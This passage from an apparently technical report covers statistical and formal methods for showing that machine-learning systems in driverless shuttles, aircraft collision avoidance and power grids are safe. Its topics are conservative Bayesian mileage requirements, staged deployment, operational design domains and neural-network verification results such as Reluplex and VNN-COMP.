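Here *ε* is the engineering goal and *θ* is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets it. In the main example, *ε* is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate, and *θ* is 90%. The floor *p_l* is 10⁻¹⁵ rather than zero because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

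Infinitely many priors satisfy these two statements. CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that *X* is at most *p*, the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. After a clean record, this prior has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability at *ε*, because among vehicles that meet the goal, those exactly at *ε* are the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above *p*, because among vehicles that exceed *p*, those closest to it are the most likely to produce a clean record. It puts no probability between *ε* and *p*, since vehicles in that range would satisfy the claim.

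Bayes' theorem then gives the guaranteed confidence after *n* clean miles:

$$\Pr(X \le p \mid n) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\big(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon},$$

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. With *θ* = 90%, the assessor needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With *θ* = 10%, the requirement is 476 million. An assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million, almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior. For a less demanding limit the mileage becomes practical. If a farm vehicle has a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a limit of 10⁻³, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 830 clean miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical rule.

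No amount of clean driving can support a limit stricter than *ε*, however, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better.

If a death occurs, the worst prior puts the 90% at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of at *ε*. A death is almost impossible at that floor, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the vehicle met its goal. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula for records with failures, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical figure rises only to 435 million. An assessor could reduce the gap by defending a higher floor, but that means arguing that even the best vehicles occasionally kill people.

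The saving therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from simulation, from formal checks on a simple backup that can stop the vehicle, or from the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Such records can be poor. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini report that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Their later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the assessment made before operation was badly wrong.

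A prior is also conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior for the other question gives answers that are too optimistic.

### Moving the evidence to another city or version

The 69 million miles support a claim about one vehicle in one set of conditions. If the company wants to operate in a second city, it could discard the old record or count every mile as if the car had driven it there. Zhao and colleagues work out what an assessor can claim between these extremes, using a third number, *φ*, for the confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for this vehicle than the first.

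If *φ* is 1, clean miles in A count fully in B, and the company needs no new ones. If *φ* is 0.99, it needs about 19 million clean miles in B, and if *φ* is 0.8, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what A needed, even though the assessor thinks B is probably no worse. This is because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to A, while for B the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse than A.

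The worst prior now has three points:

| Possibility | City A | City B | Probability when *θ* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities meet the goal | *ε* | *ε* | 0.7 |
| Both cities just break the limit | *p* | *p* | 0.1 |
| A is almost perfect and B just breaks the limit | 10⁻¹⁵ | *p* | 0.2 |

This table shows why more clean driving in A can eventually lower confidence in B. Suppose nobody drives in B. The guaranteed confidence that B meets its limit starts at 70%. Clean miles in A soon make it implausible that both cities break the limit, and after 400 million miles the confidence has risen to about 77%. But a vehicle that only just meets the goal in A should kill someone about once in 9 billion miles there. After 10 billion clean miles in A, the record fits almost perfect performance there better than performance at *ε*. In the worst prior, almost perfect performance in A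 always comes with bad performance in B, so confidence in B falls to about 54%.

This is a worst case, and the assessor might have good reasons to reject it. But "B is probably no worse than A" doesn't rule it out. The assessor would need independent evidence about B, such as a study of its junctions or a direct reason to think the vehicle meets its goal there.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give the example of a car that drives in one city through autumn and winter. The assessor wants to reuse its record for spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as rain in poor light, make up 14% of the winter driving but 9% of the summer driving. The researchers use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in no more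 than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The claim is that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The benefit then levels off, because further winter driving can't resolve the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

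The exchange rate depends on these numbers, which are invented. The example also moves from the harder season to the easier one, so the same argument wouldn't justify applying a summer record to winter. A lower share of adverse scenarios supports the 90% only if the assessor has correctly identified which scenarios are adverse for this car. Low summer sun, for example, might impair a camera more than rain does.

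### When the software changes

The same formulas apply when the company changes the software but stays in the same city, with the old version as A and the new one as B. Software changes constantly during development, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. The assessor then has to defend a value of *φ* for the new version, even though a retrained network may handle one situation better and another worse.

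Disengagements, the moments when control passes from the software to a human safety driver, are far more common than crashes and tend to become rarer as a company accumulates miles. Zhao and colleagues accept this trend as a planning tool but reject it as evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, and some dangers pass by luck without anyone noticing. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch the road less, so disengagements can fall while missed dangers rise. A trend over past versions also can't show whether the latest update made things worse. A statistical model fitted to the trend would reflect the change only once failures began to arrive earlier than predicted.

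### The detail in the log

All these calculations assume that the operating log records the relevant details. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad, whose warning about counting two kinds of failure together is described above, calculated how much difference it makes when details are missing. They consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly.

Until the monitor fails, the required number of correct decisions is the same whether or not the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure. After one failure, the number can differ. In one case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of failure occurred would calculate that about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions restore 95% confidence, but one who knows the kind and takes it into account would require about 10¹³ more.

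Under weaker prior assumptions, a single error can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of clean decisions will raise it again. This can happen when the assessor has set a floor for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure. The assessor then can't rule out that every monitor good enough to meet the target makes errors of only one kind. If the log shows an error of the other kind, none of those monitors could have produced it. Evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make both kinds of error would prevent this. When the log doesn't give the type of error, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

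Recording the type can be difficult. If a monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to work out from the data, often by simulation, what would have happened without the braking.

Salako and Muhammad also test the assumption that one decision doesn't affect the next. If the assessor has any doubt about it, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as decisions without failure accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. Failures may come in clusters, as with a shuttle that fails often in fog but could have a perfect record for months of clear weather. A very long run without failure may therefore show only that the weather stayed clear.

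### Staged deployment

Even so, proving a lifetime bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour before carrying passengers is impractical. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore consider a smaller claim, that the fleet will have no mishap over the next period of operation. If none occurs, the longer record supports the same claim for a longer period, and so on, a process they call bootstrapping.

In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. Suppose it completes *T* trips without a mishap, and the question is whether it will complete *k* times as many again. If the system is faulty, let *u* be the chance that it would have survived the first *T* trips. The guaranteed chance of success is

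$$\min_{0\le u\le 1}\;\frac{P+(1-P)\,u^{\,k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,u}.$$

The most worrying faults are moderate ones, because a gross fault would probably have appeared already and a very slight one is unlikely to appear soon. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults (*P* = 90%), and it must now run five times as long as it already has (*k* = 5). The chance that it will run without failure is then at least 94%. The worst case is a fault that had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far (*u* ≈ 0.7). If *P* = 0, the guaranteed chance of success is zero, however long the system has already run without failure.

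Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence *P* an assessor needs for a given result:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | *P* needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | *P* needed for 95% | *P* needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To predict failure-free operation for 100 times as long as the record so far, the assessor must already be almost as confident as the result requires, so the record adds very little. It adds more when the prediction covers a shorter period, and that period can grow as the system runs longer without failure. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime but only 10⁵ in its first year, when few copies are running. If strong prior evidence lets the assessor predict ten times as far ahead as the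 record, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing are enough to begin operation.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With *k* = 5 and a constant number of vehicles, one failure-free year supports the next five. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and one failure-free year supports only about another year and a half. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without failure, and the operator then adds ten vehicles a month. The period covered with 95% confidence drops to about ten months before rising again. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. An operator can therefore choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within a set limit.

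The method suits a vehicle with a simple task in a controlled place, such as a heavy truck in an open mine, where an assessor might reasonably believe that a simple safety monitor has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues expect little such confidence for cars on public roads, so they instead use a belief that the accident rate is too low to matter over a short period. If the assessor has 80% confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and wants 90% confidence of no mishap, the test fleet can grow from one vehicle in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres.

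The vehicles and their surroundings must also stay the same, or change only in ways that the assessor can show to be no worse. A summer record can't cover the following winter, and one test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will drive. A single mishap removes all the confidence. That is reasonable early on, since a mishap in the first 100,000 km would be alarming for a car meant to have fewer than one per 10⁸ km. Later it becomes a defect, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident. Bishop and colleagues say that the method can't yet handle this middle period, when accidents have occurred but are too few for ordinary statistics.

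According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Philip Koopman, who researches driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when the assessor has justified prior confidence. Even then, he argues, the first users bear more risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose the assessor accepts a 5% chance of a fatal failure somewhere in the fleet each year. The estimated risk could then be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in a first year with 10⁵ hours of operation, but only 5 × 10⁻⁹ in a later year with 10⁷ hours. The first-year figure is a hundred times higher and five times the EU's indicative limit for driverless vehicles.

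Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first but consider this ethically sound, because the risk is tolerable at every stage and experience reduces the estimate further. They compare it with the UK principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable". If nobody alters the system, its actual failure rate stays the same every year, and only the assessor's knowledge improves. But if the system turns out to be bad, the harm falls on the people around the first vehicles.

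Whether the reply succeeds depends on whose risk has to be tolerable. A limit on the whole fleet's yearly risk does little to limit the risk to one person near one of its first vehicles. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that developers should avoid shifting risk from one group to another even when the total falls. In slides from the same debate, Koopman (2024) asks for extra effort to protect vulnerable road users. The people at risk from the town's shuttles include pedestrians who never chose to be early users. The town could protect them by also limiting the estimated risk per hour from the first day, but it would then need much more evidence before running the first shuttle.

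## Defining an operating envelope and proving behaviour inside it

Before carrying passengers, the town could gather some of that evidence by writing down the conditions its shuttles may meet and checking how the software behaves in them. A test checks one situation, while a proof can cover every situation in a range, provided someone can describe both the range and the required behaviour mathematically.

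### Writing the envelope down

Developers of driverless vehicles can start from a published taxonomy, a structured list of conditions to consider. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution published in August 2020. An international standard, ISO 34503, followed in 2023. Both group conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and the last group includes both other traffic and the vehicle itself. For the invented shuttle, the entries might read:

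| Group | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | The fixed town route, paved, with street lighting | Any other road, roadworks that close a lane |
| Environment | Daylight or lit darkness, dry weather or rain | Fog, snow |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, people on foot | Police-directed traffic |
| The shuttle itself | Up to 30 km/h, all cameras working | Towing, a failed camera |

Ranges like these can permit too much. The shuttle might be safe at 30 km/h on a dry hill and at 15 km/h on a wet one, but the table above also permits 30 km/h on the wet hill. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the taxonomy, which gives the parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain each other, such as how a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed.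 The ranges are often obvious, but the links between parameters can be almost impossible to write down in advance, especially when weather is involved.

Aviation can't simply adopt the carmakers' guidance. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives several reasons, including stricter assurance requirements and a different approach to regulation.

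The table is enough to decide whether a shuttle may run this morning, but it doesn't contain the operational profile. Two towns could use the same table even if one has rain on 60 days a year and the other on 200.

### Covering 9,765,625 combinations

Suppose the developers describe the route by ten conditions, such as light, rain, crowding and speed, and divide each into five levels. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each one once would take more than 18 years at a nonstop rate of one test a minute. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road, but millions remain, so any claim to have covered the envelope depends on an argument about combinations that nobody has tested.

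One argument relies on how often the tested combinations occur. Suppose they make up 99.9% of what the shuttle encounters, and it handles all of them correctly. If nothing is known about the rest, the shuttle might fail in every one, so the argument can only show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. Testing more combinations in order of frequency lowers this limit slowly, because each new one is rarer than the last.

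Another argument is that if one or two conditions are always enough to cause a failure, the tests need only include every pair of levels. Ten conditions with five levels each form 45 pairs of conditions, each with 25 pairs of levels, or 1,125 in all. A single test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a standard mathematical design uses 81. Covering all 15,000 triples takes at most 729 tests. However, the 81 tests could easily miss a failure that needs four particular conditions at particular levels, because they include at most 13% of the 625 combinations of levels for those four conditions.

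An engineer can support the assumption for conventional software by reading the code to see which conditions it combines. The assumption is much harder to defend for a neural network because the network mixes all its inputs at every layer.

Developers may also rank conditions by difficulty and argue that passing in the hardest covers the rest. If less light always makes a detector worse, for example, a detector that passes in the darkest permitted light will also pass in brighter light. This assumption is hard to show, since a camera might do worse at dusk, when headlights come on against a bright sky, than in full darkness.

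Each of these arguments also treats a combination of conditions as a single case. "Dusk, light rain, crowded pavement" describes countless scenes, and a test uses only one of them, with particular pedestrians in particular clothing. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to build test scenarios for one envelope and concentrate on the critical ones. This makes the tests more informative, but most of the scenes within each combination remain untested.

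### Where the data and the envelope differ

Training data leave similar gaps. Hodge and colleagues draw the envelope as one area and the part that a trained model represents as a smaller area inside it. This creates two kinds of trouble spot, which need different remedies.

Some parts of the envelope lie outside the model's area because the developers collected too little data there. The rare European traffic sign mentioned earlier is one example. For the shuttle, another might be people using crutches, if only three of them appear in the training images. More data would fix this, but collecting it near the limits of the envelope can be expensive or dangerous, so researchers have begun to generate artificial examples there.

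In other trouble spots inside the model's area, the data were adequate but the model learned them badly. Hodge and colleagues describe developers who choose the training settings with the best overall score and get a model that never learned one particular sign. Collecting more pictures of that sign may not help if developers still choose settings that improve the average but leave the model unable to recognise it.

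Ordinary testing is better at finding the second kind. If the training images contain plenty of cyclists, the test images probably do too, and a separate score for cyclists will show the weakness. But if the camera crew never met anyone on crutches, test images from the same outings won't include anyone on crutches either, and the score won't reveal the gap.

Hodge and colleagues list four things to show about a dataset: it covers the whole envelope, contains nothing from outside it, has no distortions from collection or processing, and has a suitable balance between and within classes. Completeness and balance can conflict with realism. A set with equal numbers of images from every condition helps a model learn the rare conditions, but the assessor then has to reweight the results to match how often each condition occurs in operation.

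### Deriving the envelope from records

When experts can't write down the links between conditions, engineers can try to infer them from records of where a system has operated. Christensen and colleagues published a method for this in January 2026. Each recorded state *i* gets a score that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, the method combines the scores *α*ᵢ(*x*) from all *N* recorded states:

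$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

The condition counts as inside the envelope if *α*(*x*) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9923, for example, three recorded states that each score 0.8 aren't enough, because they combine to 0.992, but a fourth raises the combined score to 0.9984. States in well-recorded areas have a wider reach than isolated ones. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the envelope, the method shrinks the reach of nearby states until those conditions score below a chosen limit.

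The method merges records that match to within instrument precision, so repeated visits don't enlarge the envelope. It counts the visits separately as evidence of coverage.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true envelopes they knew. One system gives vertical advice and had 622,110 recorded states, and the other gives horizontal advice and had 385,925. The researchers drew a million test conditions for each system, half spread over a slightly enlarged range and half close to recorded states.

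| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test conditions truly inside the envelope | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Of conditions the method accepted, share truly inside | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Of conditions truly inside, share the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method therefore makes few dangerous mistakes, but it rejects about half of the valid conditions, mostly because the records contain nothing close to them. The researchers set the threshold to exclude at most 10% of new states. That guarantee applies only to states that resemble the recorded ones, so the method can still reject 54% of the valid test conditions for the horizontal system.

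A simpler method uses the convex hull, the tightest shape without holes or dents that encloses all the records. In a separate test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical envelope and checked how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of these points, while the new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples of excluded points.

The results are weaker when data is sparse and the envelope has more dimensions. On an artificial envelope with five parameters, compared with the shuttle's ten conditions, the standard settings and a fixed threshold produced a region that overlapped the true one by at most 2.9%.

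A larger problem is that the records may include times when the system operated unsafely. If the town's shuttles had often driven too fast past the school, the derived envelope would include that speed. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the result as one piece of evidence for a safety case, to be used alongside expert judgement.

### Micro-ODDs

Engineers can also define a much smaller envelope called a micro-ODD, a part of the operational design domain with tight limits on the parameters that matter for safety. The shuttle's route might have one micro-ODD for the bus lane, where there are no crossings and the shuttle travels at 30 km/h, and another for the market square, where it moves at walking pace with people on all sides.

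Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving each micro-ODD its own backup, built from conventional software that engineers can assure by established methods. In dense traffic, forward radar with emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, the backup needs to detect hazards further ahead, so it could use cameras with conventional image processing to slow the vehicle earlier. A single backup for both would brake too late on the motorway or too often in traffic.

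The vehicle then has to recognize which micro-ODD it is in, and a mistake could lead it to select the wrong backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition may be simple enough to assure, perhaps without machine learning. On a fixed route, position alone might be enough to identify the micro-ODD in most cases.

Dividing the envelope into smaller regions also splits the statistical evidence among them. Under the 3/*p* rule, showing the same bound separately for each of ten micro-ODDs takes ten times as many failure-free miles in total as showing it once for the whole envelope. Small regions help more with formal proof, because a narrower range of inputs usually makes the calculation easier.

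### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system has a property in every case. For a neural network *N*, a typical property is

$$N(x) \in Y \quad\text{for every } x \in X,$$

where *X* is a region of inputs and *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs. A proof makes the frequencies inside *X* irrelevant. In the sum that defined the probability of failure in the first section, every term for a situation in *X* is zero, whatever its weight.

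Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a tiny network computing max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) never outputs more than 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives at most 1, so adding their separate limits shows only that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. When *x* is at least 0, the second ReLU gives 0 and the first gives at most 1. When *x* is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which proves that it never exceeds 1.5.

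With 300 ReLUs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The paper also introduces an algorithm of the same name that avoids most of the splitting in practice. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily letting a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent and then correcting them. It splits into cases only when repeated corrections fail. After it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

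### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The *Reluplex* study tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a system under development to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had computed the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table of over 2 GB, which was hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

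The system uses seven inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are fed into that network. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

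Engineers had earlier run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a simulation can't rule out a bad answer between two tested points. The researchers wrote ten properties with exact numerical limits. In one, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or faster, and the aircraft at 980 or faster. The property holds if the network never advises "clear of conflict" in that region.

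| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
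| Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 hours |

The other three properties each concerned one network and took between 5.5 and 50 hours to prove.

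In the last row, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. Simulations had already hinted at this fault, and the designers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the researchers' idea of correct behaviour was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, as intended, so one that has just advised a turn may continue to do so when the intruder is far away.

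The implementation also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers checked that the accumulated error stayed small but acknowledged that this check doesn't strictly guarantee the results.

### From correct advice to avoided collisions

Aircraft could still collide even if nine of the ten properties held. In the head-on case, two aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. A strong turn in that time moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The head-on property is a sensible check on the network, but if both aircraft are at the same altitude, avoiding a collision depends on advice given much earlier.

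Proving that aircraft won't collide requires analysing the whole loop, in which the system's advice changes the flight path and the new position leads to new advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. It calculated which positions the aircraft could reach and found that none involved a collision.

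Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then tested the 45 networks. To make the task as easy as they could, they assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Their method started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance.

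Rounding the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks kept the number of cases finite. The collisions then fell into 1,267,200 groups. The method usually found a path to a collision within a minute, and the aircraft also collided on that path when the original networks were run without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of a faster intruder's path when the system turned it back in.

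Bak and Tran next narrowed the envelope to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and proved that, within it, the aircraft never collides when using the version with rounded inputs. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than most unmanned aircraft can fly, and the original design range began at 100 feet per second. Just below the proven range, at 964 feet per second, the aircraft collided again when using the original networks. The proof also covers only the version with rounding, so an operator relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft.

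The proof attempt found a collision case at 964 feet per second that random simulation missed. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. A batch averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when they began at different altitudes and converged. In 150 million such simulations, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second.

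These were early prototype networks, and the results don't describe any system now in service. They do show that collisions can still occur under ideal conditions despite 42 proofs about the advice in a head-on encounter.

### How large a network can be verified

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools that attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 problems for the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds each, producing proofs for 139 and counterexamples for the other 47. In 2017, some of these problems took days or remained unsolved.

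The best tool overall, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. It calculates bounds through the whole network on a graphics processor and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases, as in the small example above. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The problems for the largest network begin with changes to a single pixel, which allow far fewer possible inputs than changes to every pixel.

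A set of harder problems used image classifiers that developers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. Even so, the best tool settled only 38 of 60. Two of these classifiers sort small pictures into ten classes, and the property is that changing every pixel value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255 never alters the answer:

| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered test images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
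| Correct, with proof for every permitted change | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Undecided after 1,000 seconds | 6.6% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier proved fewer cases for it. If every undecided case were resolved in favour of the network being tested, the wider network would lead the standard one by 74.6% to 72.6%. Its lower proven figure may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier more than any weakness in the network.

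Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. By this measure, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer, another established tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second overall with no such answers. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

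### Worst cases in power grids

Power grids suit this kind of proof because their limits are already written as formulas. Grid operators often need to solve the optimal power flow problem. A trained neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a solver can compute it, but the approximation may violate a limit.

The average error can hide a rare overload. If a network's plans overload a line by 20 MW in only one of 10,000 demand patterns, the average overload is 0.002 MW.

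Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculate the largest constraint violation a neural network can produce for any demand in a given range. They express the neural network as a set of linear equations, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is on, and use an optimizer to search for the worst case. On test grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as large as the worst that conventional methods had found.

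The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demands used in training, which random samples seldom reach. If 20 demands vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all of them fall in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges is about 1 in 10¹⁴. Venzke and colleagues reduced the worst case by training on a wider range than the network would have to handle, so that the operating range no longer extended to the edges of the data.

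The 2026 competition included networks for the full alternating-current version of the problem, whose formulas contain sines and cosines. In each of the 69 cases, the verifier had to determine whether the network's plan could break one kind of constraint, such as a line's limit or a generator's, by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved that this could not happen in 62 cases and found counterexamples in six.

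The designers had adjusted the tolerances and the range of demands in these problems until a simple search found no violations. The six counterexamples are therefore violations that the search missed. The adjustment also limits what the 62 proofs show, because a grid operator would need tolerances based on the equipment. The problems also start from demand patterns known to have a workable plan, and the variations on those patterns don't exactly follow the physics of the grid.

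### What a proof can't cover

For the shuttle, an equivalent proof would show that the detector reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one. Stating this formally requires a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that the difficulty arises because safety requirements, such as avoiding a collision, refer to objects and their positions, while a vision network receives pixels.

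Verifiers often prove robustness instead, as with the image classifiers above. They take one picture with a known answer and prove that small changes to the picture don't change the answer. This rules out some strange failures near that picture but gives no information about a different person in a different street. The changes can be physically tiny. In one set of the competition's problems, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the shuttle covers in about a millionth of a second at 30 km/h.

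A more ambitious substitute is a second network, called a generator, that draws images from a few numbers. In another set of problems, the generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that represent everything else in the scene. The verifier treats the generator and the network under test as one large network, and tries to prove that the estimated distance is close to the true one. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs cover every image the generator can draw within the stated ranges, but experiments are needed to check whether real streets look like those images.

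Zheng and colleagues would therefore use proof only for parts of the system whose correct behaviour people can specify. For the shuttle, the detector could produce an explicit list of objects with positions and uncertainties, and engineers could prove that the planning software brakes in time for every list within certain limits. They would need statistical evidence for the remaining assumption, that the list is close enough to the truth. This arrangement makes the assumption visible, but it still doesn't protect a person whom the detector leaves off the list.

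Any such proof also holds only inside its region. If engineers prove that the shuttle stops in time on roads with at least a certain grip, the proof gives no assurance on black ice, even if it applied a metre earlier. It covers only one set of network weights, so engineers have to run the verifier again after retraining the network. Engineers can rely on the proof only while something checks that the road, the weather and the software still match their assumptions.

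## Controlled experiments on changed conditions

A proof covers one region of inputs, but researchers can learn how a system behaves outside the conditions its developers prepared for by deliberately changing those conditions. They usually train a model under one set of conditions, test it under both that set and a different one, and compare the results.

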